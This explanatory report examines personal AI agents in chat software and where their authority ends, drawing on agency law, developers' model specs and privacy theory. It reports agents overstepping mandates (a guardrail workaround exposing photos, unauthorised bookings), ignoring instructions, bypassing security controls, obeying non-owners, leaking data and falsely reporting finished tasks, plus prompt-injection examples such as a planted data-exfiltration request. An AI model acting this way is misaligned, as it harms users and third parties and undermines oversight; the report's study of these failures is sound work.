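# Personal AI agents in chat software: the limits of their authority across work and private life

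## What these agents are and what a mandate is

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person through that person's accounts. The user writes to it in a chat window, and it searches mail, fills in forms, books travel, updates business records or drafts letters. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which stops once it has answered, a personal agent keeps running between conversations. It can work for hours after the user has closed the app, and some agents also look for work that nobody has assigned.

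Personal AI agents are new. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* presented a forerunner that carried out tasks on request using its own virtual computer. The Indian Express, in *Elon Musk's answer to Claude Cowork*, dates the breakthrough to November 2025 and credits OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own machines. Large companies have since turned the idea into products for the home and the office, which now read the mail and calendars of people with jobs, families and bank accounts. Such an agent can nearly always do more than its user has asked, so somebody has to decide where its authority ends.

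### One request from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager who uses Grok Bot writes to her agent from a taxi: "Find the confirmation for my flight on Friday." SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now a division of SpaceX) built Grok Bot with the coding company Cursor. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot* uses "Bot" to mean a single persistent agent with a name.

Two pieces of software handle her message. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out digital work, call them the model and the harness. The model interprets the request and proposes what to do. The harness, the program around the model, gathers the text the model will read (the new message, stored notes, earlier results), carries out each proposed step, and passes the result back for the next decision. This loop may repeat many times for a request that takes the user five seconds to type. The workspace consists of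 the files, applications, records and people that these steps involve.

The agent would naturally start by searching her mail. The harness runs the search through a connector, a link that lets the agent read or act in another service. She set up this connector some time ago by logging in to Gmail and consenting. According to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the access tokens from that login stay on Cursor's servers, and the Bot uses the mail tool without receiving them.

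Suppose the search finds a message from the airline that contains only a link to the booking. The Bot then needs a browser, which it has on a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre that stays on when her laptop is closed and keeps files and signed-in sessions between tasks. To sign in to the airline's site, the Bot tries a login from Cursor's password store, then one from a connected password manager. If neither works, it shows her a secure form. Cursor states that the software fills in values from its own store and from the form without the Bot seeing them. If the airline requires a passkey or an approval on another device, the Bot gives her control of the screen for that step and then continues.

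With the booking open, the agent reports the code and the departure time in the chat. It may also save something to its memory, the information it stores from one task and uses in later ones. Grok Bot's memory holds stable preferences, important facts and summaries of past work, so it would probably save her usual airline. Cursor advises users to leave facts that change in the source system and to have the Bot reopen current data before a consequential decision. This is sound advice for departure times, since they can change after the Bot first reads them.

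If she had asked for a new booking, the agent might have ended with a question instead of a report. Meta's agent Muse, for instance, checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, as ETV Bharat reported in *Meta Launches Muse, A Personal AI Agent That Can Handle Tasks* (2026).

### What is on the market

Slackbot is part of Slack, the workplace chat service. Slack's owner, Salesforce (2026), announced Slackbot's general availability on 13 January 2026. *Slack rolls out agentic AI Slackbot for enterprise users* (The Mainstream, 2026) described a phased launch for customers on the Business+ and Enterprise+ plans.

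SpaceXAI released Grok Bot on 11 August as a beta for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium (*Introducing Grok Bot*, 2026). The company opened it to large organisations on 3 September (*Grok Bot for Enterprise*, 2026) and released version 1.0 on 2 November. SpaceXAI's *Meet Grok Bot* now lists plans that include it from $30 a month.

Meta released its personal AI agent, Muse, on 8 September for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that Muse works only in the United States so far, through its own app or WhatsApp, and that Meta modelled it on OpenClaw. The basic version is free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month (Khaleej Times, 2026).

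OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots. Pro and Business Premium subscribers in eligible markets got them that day and Enterprise customers got a beta, according to The Indian Express. A dot can work with more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Since 28 October, some Pro users in the US have also been able to reach theirs by ordinary text message, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026). Anthropic had introduced Claude Duet the week before. It is a research preview with a waiting list, open to US subscribers on the Pro and Max plans and meant for professionals and small-business owners, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent*.

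Firm numbers on use are scarce. The Indian Express cites an outside estimate from the market research company Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million Muse downloads in the first two weeks. Download counts don't show how many people went on to connect a mailbox.

An analyst quoted in the CBS News article *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* sees dots as a product for professionals and Muse as one for consumers. That seems a fair description of their marketing, but it is less useful for predicting what information each agent will handle. OpenAI also offers dots for travel arrangements and budgeting, and a sales manager who installs Muse at home may well connect the calendar that holds her customer meetings.

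### One person's agent and a team's agent

Slackbot is an agent for one employee at a time. According to Slack, it searches the messages, files and connected data that the employee already has permission to see, so two colleagues who ask the same question may get different answers.

A Team Bot in Grok Bot, by contrast, takes tasks from everyone on a team and builds up knowledge from all of them. SpaceXAI presents this as a main feature of version 1.0 in *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026). OpenAI sells companies "specialist dots", which are even further from the personal model. Each can have its own credentials and access to company systems. Such an agent has an agent identity, meaning accounts and permissions that belong to the agent and not to any human user.

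A private agent usually has only one person it can be acting for when it sends a message, but the person a shared agent acts for can change from one message to the next. Under Cursor's rules, a teammate's shared Bot has to ask before it uses your accounts, and when a shared Bot passes work to another Bot from a Slack channel, it does so on behalf of whoever mentioned it in the thread. The colleague who set the Bot up may have had nothing to do with the request.

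### Access and mandate

An agent's access is what it is technically able to read or change. In the flight example, that includes her whole inbox, which contains the airline's message as well as a draft contract for a customer, a note from her son's school and a test result from a clinic. The agent may also be able to do more than read. Muse can send email on its user's behalf, and a dot sent an invoice for one of OpenAI's testers after the tester approved it.

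The agent's mandate is what someone has authorised it to do, for whom, toward whom and for how long. Her message makes each of these fairly clear. The agent may look for one confirmation and tell her what it found. It acts for her and has no authority to deal with anyone else, and its mandate ends when she has the answer. The mandate doesn't cover opening the clinic's letter, sending the itinerary to her husband (even if he would like to have it) or accepting the upgrade that the airline offers on the same page, though the connector may permit all three.

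An agent with a narrow errand should get narrow access, but only up to a point, because it can't tell which message holds the confirmation until it has searched the others. The way people grant access also gives agents much more than they need. In Grok Bot, a connected app is available to every Bot that the user runs, whatever each Bot's job. The user consents once per account, though her errands change with every message. The Indian Express observes that agents like dots work best with broad access to data, apps and accounts, which gives users a reason to connect more than any single errand needs.

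Xu and colleagues keep the two things apart in their formal account. A task *T* specifies the objective, the constraints, the permissions and the conditions for valid completion. The workspace *E* contains whatever the agent works on. They write the assessment of a piece of work as

*S* = *V*(*T*, *E*₀, *τ*, *E*, *O*),

where *V* is the check, *E*₀ the workspace at the start, *τ* the record of actions and feedback along the way, *E* the workspace afterwards and *O* the outcome. Because *T* is a separate input, the same actions in the same inbox can pass against one task and fail against another. Forwarding the itinerary to her husband is correct if she asked for it and a breach if she didn't, though the mailbox looks identical in both cases. The record *τ* counts too: an agent that returned the right booking code after reading the clinic's letter would have a good outcome and a bad record.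 The definition assumes that a person or an organisation hands over the work and sets its terms. It offers less help when an employer and a family both have a say.

The companies' own documentation distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. In *Approvals, security, and privacy*, SpaceXAI suggests a request that tells a Bot to reconcile advertising data and draft a budget change without changing the campaign or messaging the agency. Those restrictions would be unnecessary if the Bot were unable to do either. OpenAI's help pages also treat what a dot can access and when it needs approval as separate topics.

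There is some evidence that agents overstep their mandates. Shortly before the launch of Muse, a Meta employee reported that the agent had worked around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos when asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. Reuters saw the internal post, and Khaleej Times carried the account. This is a single case from testing, so we can't infer from it how often this happens to customers. OpenAI has since held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell slightly short of the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorization", according to a company safety executive quoted by CBS News. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played this down, calling the model "a little bit worse" on a few tests. Even on his milder reading, a capable model can fail to keep to its mandate, and a company has to test for this.

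An agent can also have a mandate without the access it needs. If she asks the agent to check her in for a flight and the airline requires a passkey, the agent has permission to do the task but can't complete it. This is a nuisance, but she finds out because the work stops, whereas nothing similar alerts her when the agent has more access than its mandate covers.

### Whose claims meet in the chat

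A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. A recipient is anyone who receives the agent's messages, or feels the effects of its acts, without having chosen to use it. Around the sales manager's agent there are at least these parties:

- The user, who is a principal and usually the one who connected the accounts.
- Her employer, which may be a principal too when the agent does its work. On a Cursor team plan an administrator can switch off a connector for everyone, whatever the individual employee would prefer.
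- Recipients, such as a customer, a teacher or her husband. They had no part in setting up the agent, and its mistakes can land on them.
- The provider, which runs the model and the cloud computer and builds in rules of its own. Meta, for example, has a separate system called Sentinel check what Muse tries to do online.
- The connected platforms, from Gmail to the airline. They decide how someone signs in and when a session expires. Cursor tells users to have the Bot pause at such a check and not work around it.

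Companies are mostly building agents that work across all parts of a user's life, which brings together these parties that would seldom meet if each part had its own agent. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, told the Financial Times that the company wants an agent "capable of helping you across everything in your life", including work, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. Users of dots can add any new task to the same chat without starting a separate thread. Grok Bot divides work among several named Bots, but all of a user's Bots share one computer, and the sample screen in SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) lists a flat search in San Francisco alongside a shaky sales account and a pile of expense receipts.

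Each of those jobs belongs to a context, a part of life with its own expectations about conduct and information. A salesperson may send three messages in a week to a customer who hasn't replied, but it would be odd to do the same to a child's teacher. A landlord, unlike a customer, can reasonably ask for proof of salary. The agent gets few signs of which expectations apply within a single thread, because the same person is typing in the same box.

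*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on persistent personal agents, describes a work trip that clashes with a parent–teacher meeting the user promised weeks earlier to attend. An agent that handles one task at a time could easily clear the calendar for the trip. Wu and colleagues want the agent to look for a later departure, and to bring the conflict back to the user if neither appointment can move. That seems right, although it requires the agent to give weight to a promise that isn't in the current request.

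In an office example from Wu and colleagues, a project manager's agent learns of a defect serious enough to block a release. The agent may postpone the internal launch, correct the shared schedule and notify the teams that relied on the old date. It may not waive the engineers' objection or change what the sales team has promised a customer, because the project manager couldn't do either herself. Wu and colleagues therefore tie an agent's freedom to "delegated domains". The same agent might act alone in one domain and ask at every step in another, and the user can revoke the delegation at any time. This works best when a task falls clearly into one domain. A Friday flight may belong to both work and private life if the user's employer is paying for it and it leaves an hour before a meeting at her son's school.

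## How a mandate is set, and who may change it

The Friday flight was awkward because one request belonged to two parts of the user's life. Most requests are unclear simply because people leave much unsaid when they delegate a task. The agent has to fill in the rest from saved instructions, the way the user handled similar jobs before, and whatever it can work out about her situation. These sources don't all deserve the same weight, and they sometimes contradict each other.

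### Five elements

Suppose the sales manager writes to her agent, "Send Halden the new prices." Halden is one of her customers. Her message specifies only some of the five elements of her mandate.

- Action: what the agent may do. Her words settle this. The agent may send something, which is more than drafting it and a good deal less than negotiating over it.
- Object: what the agent acts on. "The new prices" probably means the October list, which sits in a folder next to a version showing the company's margins. The agent has to infer this from file names and dates.
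- Audience: whom the act reaches. She named a company and no person. Past practice can fill the gap, since the last three price lists went to a buyer called Dana, with a copy to Dana's assistant.
- Purpose: what the act is for, and whose interest it serves. Her calendar shows a renewal meeting with Halden on Thursday, so the agent can infer that the prices are for that meeting and that it is acting for her as an employee.
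- Period: how long the authority lasts. She may have a standing rule for this, a saved instruction that says which actions the agent may take alone and which need approval. If her rule is that permission to write to a customer covers one message, the agent can't send Halden a reminder on Friday.

Any of the four sources could have settled any of the elements. She might have typed Dana's name, saved a rule that price lists go only to buyers, or left the agent to guess from job titles.

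An express instruction is the best evidence of what the sales manager wants now, but it covers only what she thought of while typing. A standing rule covers more cases, but she wrote it before this one came up. Past practice is weaker evidence than it looks. Dana's assistant got three earlier lists and nobody objected, which may mean that the sales manager approved or that she never noticed. Inference is the agent's own guess. A wrong guess about the file format means somebody has to convert a file, but a wrong guess about which list to send reveals the margins to Halden, and no later message can undo that. Guesses should therefore settle only the low-stakes, reversible parts of a mandate, and an agent should have instructions in her own words before it adds a new person to the audience or spends her money.

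### A dinner reservation in New York

A case in Mint shows how an agent can do the kind of task its user assigned and still get the mandate wrong. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, uses an agent from the start-up Instinct through the Messages app on her iPhone. On a trip to New York, she had it handle her dinner reservations. It told her, "I went ahead and booked this," but she had other plans that night and says the agent knew about them. The restaurant charged a no-show fee of $50 a head, so Benning had the agent cancel and ask for the fee to be waived. The restaurant agreed.

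This is one user's account, and Mint gives neither her exact instruction nor Instinct's version. Benning also says that the agent works perfectly 90% of the time. Still, the five elements help locate the mistake. Handling reservations normally includes making them, so the action was probably within the mandate. The audience was right too, since booking a table requires contacting a restaurant. The agent got the object and the purpose wrong, because her mandate covered only dinners on evenings when she was free. She may never have stated that limit, but people don't, because a table on any other evening is no use to them.

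The agent probably either didn't check her plans when it booked, or saw them and misjudged whether they clashed with dinner. Checking the calendar before every booking would fix the first problem. For the second, the agent should ask her, because only she knows whether drinks at six rule out dinner at eight.

The agent needed new authority to cancel the reservation. Permission to make reservations doesn't obviously include permission to cancel them, and cancelling late can trigger the fee the user wants to avoid. Benning might also have preferred to keep the table and drop her other plans. When she told the agent to cancel and to ask about the fee, she gave it a new mandate for both actions.

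### Actual authority in agency law

Agency law has developed rules for what people may do when they act for others on incomplete instructions. The American Law Institute set out the American rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). Under section 2.01, an agent acts with actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wishes the agent to act that way. The principal can communicate through conduct as well as words, so past practice can support that belief.

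Under Section 2.02, an agent's authority covers the acts that the principal named or implied, and acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context, including circumstances the agent has notice of. Lawyers often call the unspoken part of this authority "implied authority".

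Apply this to a human assistant in New York. Giving the restaurant Benning's name and the size of the party is incidental to booking a table. Accepting a customary cancellation policy probably is too, though a $50 fee for each guest is high enough that a careful assistant might mention it. Booking the evening of a known engagement is different. The assistant has notice of the other plans, and no reasonable person with that knowledge would believe that Benning wanted the table. The assistant would have lacked actual authority for that night, unless Benning had named the date herself, in which case the assistant should have pointed out the clash. (Whether the restaurant could have held her to the fee anyway depends on apparent authority, which turns on what the principal leads the other side to believe.)

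The Restatement's test depends on the agent's understanding at the time of acting, which suits always-on software very well. A personal agent may receive an instruction on Monday and carry it out on Thursday, by which time the meeting has moved or the customer has resigned. An agent that follows the test has to check for such changes before it acts.

Notice is harder to apply to an AI agent. A human assistant has notice of what she has read or heard. Benning's plans might have been in a calendar the agent could open, in its stored memory, or in a message from the week before, but the harness gives the model only a selection of this material at each step. If the plans weren't in that selection, it is unclear whether the agent "knew" about them. The fairest rule is to count whatever it could easily have checked. A calendar lookup takes seconds, so an agent has less excuse than a busy assistant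 for not making one.

The test also refers to what the agent believes, and people disagree about whether software believes anything. One can largely avoid that disagreement by asking what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same information. The record of the agent's searches and actions shows what information it had.

The standard of actual authority is a good guide to how a personal agent should behave, but it is least helpful in deciding who should pay when the agent misbehaves. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so Instinct's agent would not count as a legal agent. A human agent who oversteps can owe compensation, and the rule about reasonable beliefs partly protects honest people who misread an instruction. Software has no money to lose and needs no such protection. Even if Instinct's agent had made an understandable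 mistake, somebody would still have had to bear the loss from the fee or the empty table.

### What the developers have written down

The companies that train the models have also written standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), allows a model to act alone only within a scope that the model and the user both understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must pause. It also has an end time, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope.

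OpenAI suggested keeping each scope as a short record with fields for the permitted tools, limits on those tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, plus a space for free text. These fields cover action and period well. Audience and purpose have no field, so they would have to go into the free text. This gap seems a weakness in an agent that writes to people, because a harness can enforce a spending limit far more easily than a sentence about who should see the result.

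In the document's main example, a user planning a business trip to London asks the model to book flights, transport and a hotel near Canary Wharf through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model restates the task, including a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and its own assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether this is right. The user can then correct any wrong assumptions before anything is booked. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the current edition of 29 October 2026 keeps this example and the rule that the model may not exceed the agreed limits, even to the user's advantage.

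In other respects the current edition gives the model more room for judgement. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI now treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and wants models to understand what users, developers and the company mean and value instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. This brings OpenAI's approach closer to the Restatement's, with the same risk that an agent reads too much into what someone has said.

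Several of OpenAI's examples limit that risk. In one that Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, the user has given standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000. The model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details, because even though the payment would satisfy the wording of the rule, the money might not go to the supplier the user meant to pay.

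*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a third example. A user asks for chicken pad thai from a nearby restaurant for under $20, and an old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It rejects both ordering without mentioning the allergy and adding the note without telling the user. The blogger finds the dish a strange choice, since pad thai normally contains peanuts, but agrees with the broader point. An agent that worked this way would have told Benning that it had found a table and that she seemed to be busy that night.

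When a model does rely on inference, OpenAI wants the user to be able to see it. In a job-offer example in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model may use a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, as long as it shows this assumption and lets the user correct it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI also forbids the model to treat its prediction of what someone will decide "as a decision the user has already made". This limit is useful for personal agents because an agent that has read someone's mail for a year may predict her choices very well before she makes them.

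OpenAI settles conflicts over a mandate through a chain of command. Its own fixed rules, which it calls root level, come first, followed by its system messages, the application developer's instructions and the user's instructions. A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level. If a user has told the model to stop her ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a lava cake, the model checks whether she means to make an exception, and orders the cake if she does. Clubic adds that the model need not ask about cupcakes for her child's class, because they fall outside the purpose of the rule. The blogger would let people bind themselves more firmly, so that a past instruction could at least seriously hinder a later one. That is attractive for sweets and gambling, but it would be risky as a general default because people save rules carelessly and their circumstances change.

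The new edition also changes the rule on controlling side effects, which in OpenAI's 2025 examples included spending money, sending email, deleting files and expanding permissions. In 2025 this was a root-level rule, which nobody could override. It is now a user-level principle, which a user or developer can expressly set aside. The blogger regrets the change but cites an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes little practical difference. That may be right for users, who could already authorise most side effects, but recipients are in a different position. Under the 2025 text, models were meant to minimise disruption to non-users as well as users, so a user who waives that care gives up a protection that partly belongs to other people. Other parts of the Spec, such as the value of minimising harm, still protect recipients to some extent. OpenAI has also added a rule against getting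 round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules, and thezvi thinks OpenAI's latest edition has widened this contrast between the two companies. On scope, though, they want much the same thing. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a highly conscientious professional would in its position, which includes staying within what its principals have asked and authorised, handling the access they give it responsibly, and raising concerns while respecting their decision. Those principals are Anthropic, the operator (the business that deploys Claude) and the user. Claude should be especially careful just before destructive or irreversible steps, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

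These documents are statements of intent. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI's published compliance tests cover text-only conversations. The company runs other tests internally to measure behaviour in agentic settings, where the model acts through tools. Outsiders therefore can't use the published results to judge how often a dot exceeds its mandate.

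Internal testing led OpenAI to hold back one release, GPT-6.1 Astra, over problems with scope and authorisation. The announcement came the day before the launch of dots, which run on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to CBS News. Neither the safety executive's statement nor Altman's reply included a figure, so we can't tell how far the model fell short or how much better its predecessor did.

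Even a small shortfall could matter in an agent that works all day. If an agent took 200 actions a week and overstepped once in every thousand, it would commit a breach about every five weeks, and its user might not notice. Doubling the error rate might look like a slight decline on a test, but it would double the number of wrong emails. OpenAI's decision to hold back the model over this was sound, and Altman's reassurance would be more convincing if it came with the test results.

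### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, provides the largest body of evidence on how agents depart from their users' wishes. It examines "agentic delegation failures", cases in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out a task. An agent can fail in this sense and still deliver a good result. Mittal and colleagues cite earlier work by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regret delegating when an agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the output as successful.

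The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a first list of failures by hand from 120 posts, used a language model to look for missing categories, and reviewed its suggestions. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups, whose initials spell MANDATE. A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

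| Group | Share of reported failures | What users complain about |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent runs on without progress, wastes money or stops too early |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or abandons an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It gives a false account of its work, tools or sources |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It acts outside the task, or without asking when it should |
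| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It is overconfident, flattering or too quick to agree |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals data to people or tools that shouldn't have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It satisfies a measure of success without doing the job |

The acronym covers more than a "mandate" in the sense of authority. For example, an agent that runs up a bill while stuck in a loop may have stayed within its task. Autonomy boundary failures are the closest match to that narrower sense. Within that group, users most often described work outside the task (7.5% of all failures) and consequential steps taken without asking (4.2%). Bypassing a security control made up 1.3%.

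Violations of explicit instructions are more troubling, because an explicit instruction is the strongest evidence of a mandate. They account for 13.0% of all reported failures, more than any other category except continuing to run without making progress. Adherence failures fell from about 31% of reports to 21% over the 18 months. This may mean that models have become better at following instructions, but a falling share of reports doesn't prove that the failures became rarer.

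The numbers are based on what people post. The collection leans towards communities that discuss coding, and users may be more likely to write about a striking failure than a dull one. The classifier was usually right when it flagged a failure (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures in a validation sample of 95 posts. It had already flagged most of the posts in that sample, so it may have missed a larger share in the full collection.

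To learn how common the failures are, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories, said whether they had experienced something similar, and rated how serious and how easy to notice it was. The scenarios turned out to be necessary, because only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure when first asked for an example from memory.

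Most raters (15 of 17) had encountered agents that agreed with them too readily. Far fewer had experienced a bypassed security control (5 of 17) or exposed information (1 of 14), but participants judged these two problems the most serious, at 4.24 and 4.14 on a five-point scale. Unnecessary requests for permission scored only 1.93, which suggests that users would accept many such requests to avoid one serious overstep.

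Across all categories, participants tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Several autonomy failures were rated both serious and hard to notice, including acting without asking and giving too much power to sub-agents, the helper agents to which an agent passes work. Benning found out about her dinner because the agent told her. If it had forwarded her itinerary to the wrong person and said nothing, she might still not know. A low number of reported oversteps is therefore weak evidence that oversteps are rare.

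Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, who gave their opinions on how noticeable failures would be. Nobody tested whether participants would catch a failure in live work. Software engineers made up 45% of the participants and researchers 32%. People who use agents for school forms and restaurant bookings may notice fewer failures, because they have no equivalent of the tools that show a programmer every changed line.

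After an agent made changes outside its task, one participant discarded all of its work and redid the intended fix by hand. The participant then began to spell out the limits of each job and to check the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Participants also tended to respond to autonomy failures by changing the agent's permissions. That makes sense because agents often ignore instructions. A clearer mandate helps, but reducing an agent's access helps even when it misreads the mandate.

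### When several people speak

So far, one person has been giving the instructions. In a Slack channel or a family group, the agent also reads messages from people who have no authority over it or who have authority over something else.

OpenAI's chain of command does little to settle who may change an agent's mandate when several people share a channel. In the 2025 Spec, the application labels each message by role, such as developer or user. Two colleagues could both be labelled "user", and a later instruction at the same level replaces an earlier one. Read literally, a colleague's message at three o'clock would cancel the owner's instruction from two. To prevent this, the harness has to identify the owner to the model and specify what the others may ask for. Anthropic's constitution explicitly allows an operator to tell Claude how much authority to give different users. One user may direct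 a project's design while another controls its budget, as in a large organisation.

If a colleague writes "Move the Halden meeting to Friday" in the team channel, the sales manager's own agent should take this to mean only that the colleague wants the meeting moved. It can tell her and ask whether to move it, but it shouldn't act on the colleague's word alone, even if her calendar connector allows it and the colleague sounds certain. She could set a standing rule that gives her deputy authority over internal meetings, but the agent shouldn't infer that authority from the deputy's tone. A shared agent works differently because colleagues are supposed to instruct it, though whose accounts it should use for each of them is a separate problem.

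Forwarded text is harder, because the user may want the agent to act on some of it. Suppose she forwards an email from Halden and writes "please deal with this". In the email, the customer asks for the signed contract by Friday and also asks what terms other customers received. Her message authorises the agent to answer the email, perhaps by sending the contract, but it doesn't make every request in the email her instruction. Under the 2025 Spec, quoted text, web pages and tool outputs have no authority unless someone with authority gives it to them. Anthropic likewise asks Claude to treat instructions in a shared email as information to consider when deciding what to do for its principals.

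Some instructions in documents are there to deceive the agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to her team. The text ends with a request to search her mailbox for sensitive data and forward it to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd request and act on it only if she confirms it. In another example, the user tells the model to follow the IT department's instructions on an internal web page, but someone has tampered with the page to add an order to disable two-factor authentication. The user has given the page some authority, but for improving security, so the model should question an instruction that weakens it.

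*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, shows how real agents can behave under these pressures. The team set up autonomous agents in a live laboratory environment with persistent memory, email accounts, file systems, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some in good faith and some trying to make them misbehave. The paper documents eleven cases.

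In some cases, agents obeyed people who were not their owners. They also disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their own systems and adopted unsafe practices from other agents. Several times, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it had not, a kind of false report that Mittal and colleagues found in 10.3% of their Reddit failures. Shapira and colleagues attribute the agents' problems partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a dependable account of whom the agent serves, whom it merely deals with and what it owes to each.

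This exploratory study shows that such failures can occur in agents with ordinary tools. Many of the participants were looking for weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often the failures would occur in an office where most people mean well. The agents also used models from early 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken. But even without an attacker, a helpful agent can obey the wrong person because that person sounds confident, as many colleagues in an office do.

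An agent should take particular care with second-hand permission, such as a colleague writing "She's fine with it" in the channel, even though the claim may be true. Anthropic's constitution covers a similar case. If another AI agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and check consequential approvals against other information. The same approach suits approvals passed on by people. The sales manager gave the original instruction in a private chat with her agent, so the agent can ask her there whether she agreed to send Halden the discount.

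## Which information may pass between work and private life

An agent can be authorised to send a message and still include information it shouldn't share. When the sales manager tells her agent to move a meeting, she authorises it to write to the attendees. She doesn't say which reasons it may give them, and an agent that has read her mail could disclose many facts her colleagues don't know.

### Contextual integrity

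Most research on this problem starts from the work of Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology. Her article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argued that people disclose information in settings that have norms about where it may go next, and that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows those norms. She thought that dividing information into secret and public misses what people care about. A patient can describe a symptom to her doctor without losing privacy, however sensitive the symptom is, but she loses privacy if the doctor repeats it to her employer.

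Researchers describe a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the sender passes the information on, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent or because a law requires it. A change in any of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

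Suppose a clinic offers the sales manager a scan on Wednesday at two, when she has a sales review. She writes to her agent, "Move Wednesday's review, I'll be at the clinic. Tell whoever needs to know." A colleague who attends the review and her manager need to know, and so does her husband, because she can't collect their son from school. In all three messages, she is the sender (through her agent) and the subject of the information, and the type of information is a medical appointment. The recipient and the transmission principle differ.

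| Recipient | Condition that applies | What the agent may send |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Colleagues coordinate their time and don't owe each other reasons | She can't make Wednesday at two. Would Thursday at ten work? |
| Manager | An employer may ask for what it needs to record an absence | She will be out from one to four. The word "medical" only if the leave rules require a category |
| Husband | Spouses share a great deal, but a patient decides when to share news about her health | She will be late. Can he collect their son? The scan only if she has told him or asks the agent to |

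The husband is the hardest case. People usually tell a spouse more than they tell a manager, so an agent that ranked recipients by closeness would share the clinic's letter with him. But his wife may not want to worry him until she has the result. The agent can't tell from the letter whether he already knows, and the message about the school run doesn't need it.

The other parameters also affect what may be shared. If the appointment is her son's, the subject is a child, and his father can normally hear all about it. If the clinic writes to her manager directly, the sender is different, and the clinic breaches its duty of confidence even if it writes exactly what she would have written.

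An agent can also leak information without writing a message. If it blocks out Wednesday afternoon with an entry titled "MRI, Dr Osei", everyone who can open her calendar learns about the scan. Agents can also receive information that wasn't meant for them. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, a personal agent that someone brought into a group chat with friends. When another friend confided something to the group, Liv could store it somewhere that friend couldn't see and had never agreed to, so the friend had misjudged who would receive it. In the extreme case, where several people all share one agent, *PiSAs* (2026), a test of systems that serve multiple people, counts every attribute as visible to someone who shouldn't see it.

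### One calendar or two

Communities share norms, but individuals differ in how far they let their roles mix. For *Home and Work* (1996), the sociologist Christena Nippert-Eng interviewed employees of a research laboratory and placed people on a scale from segmentation, where home and work stay apart, to integration, where they overlap. For example, some people kept one calendar and one key ring for everything, while others had separate ones for home and work.

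*All in a Day's Work* (2000), by the management scholars Blake Ashforth, Glen Kreiner and Mel Fugate, argues that both separating work and private roles and mixing them have drawbacks. Someone who separates her roles can keep problems at work out of her home life, but finds it harder to switch between them. Someone who mixes them switches easily, but has more trouble keeping one from interfering with the other.

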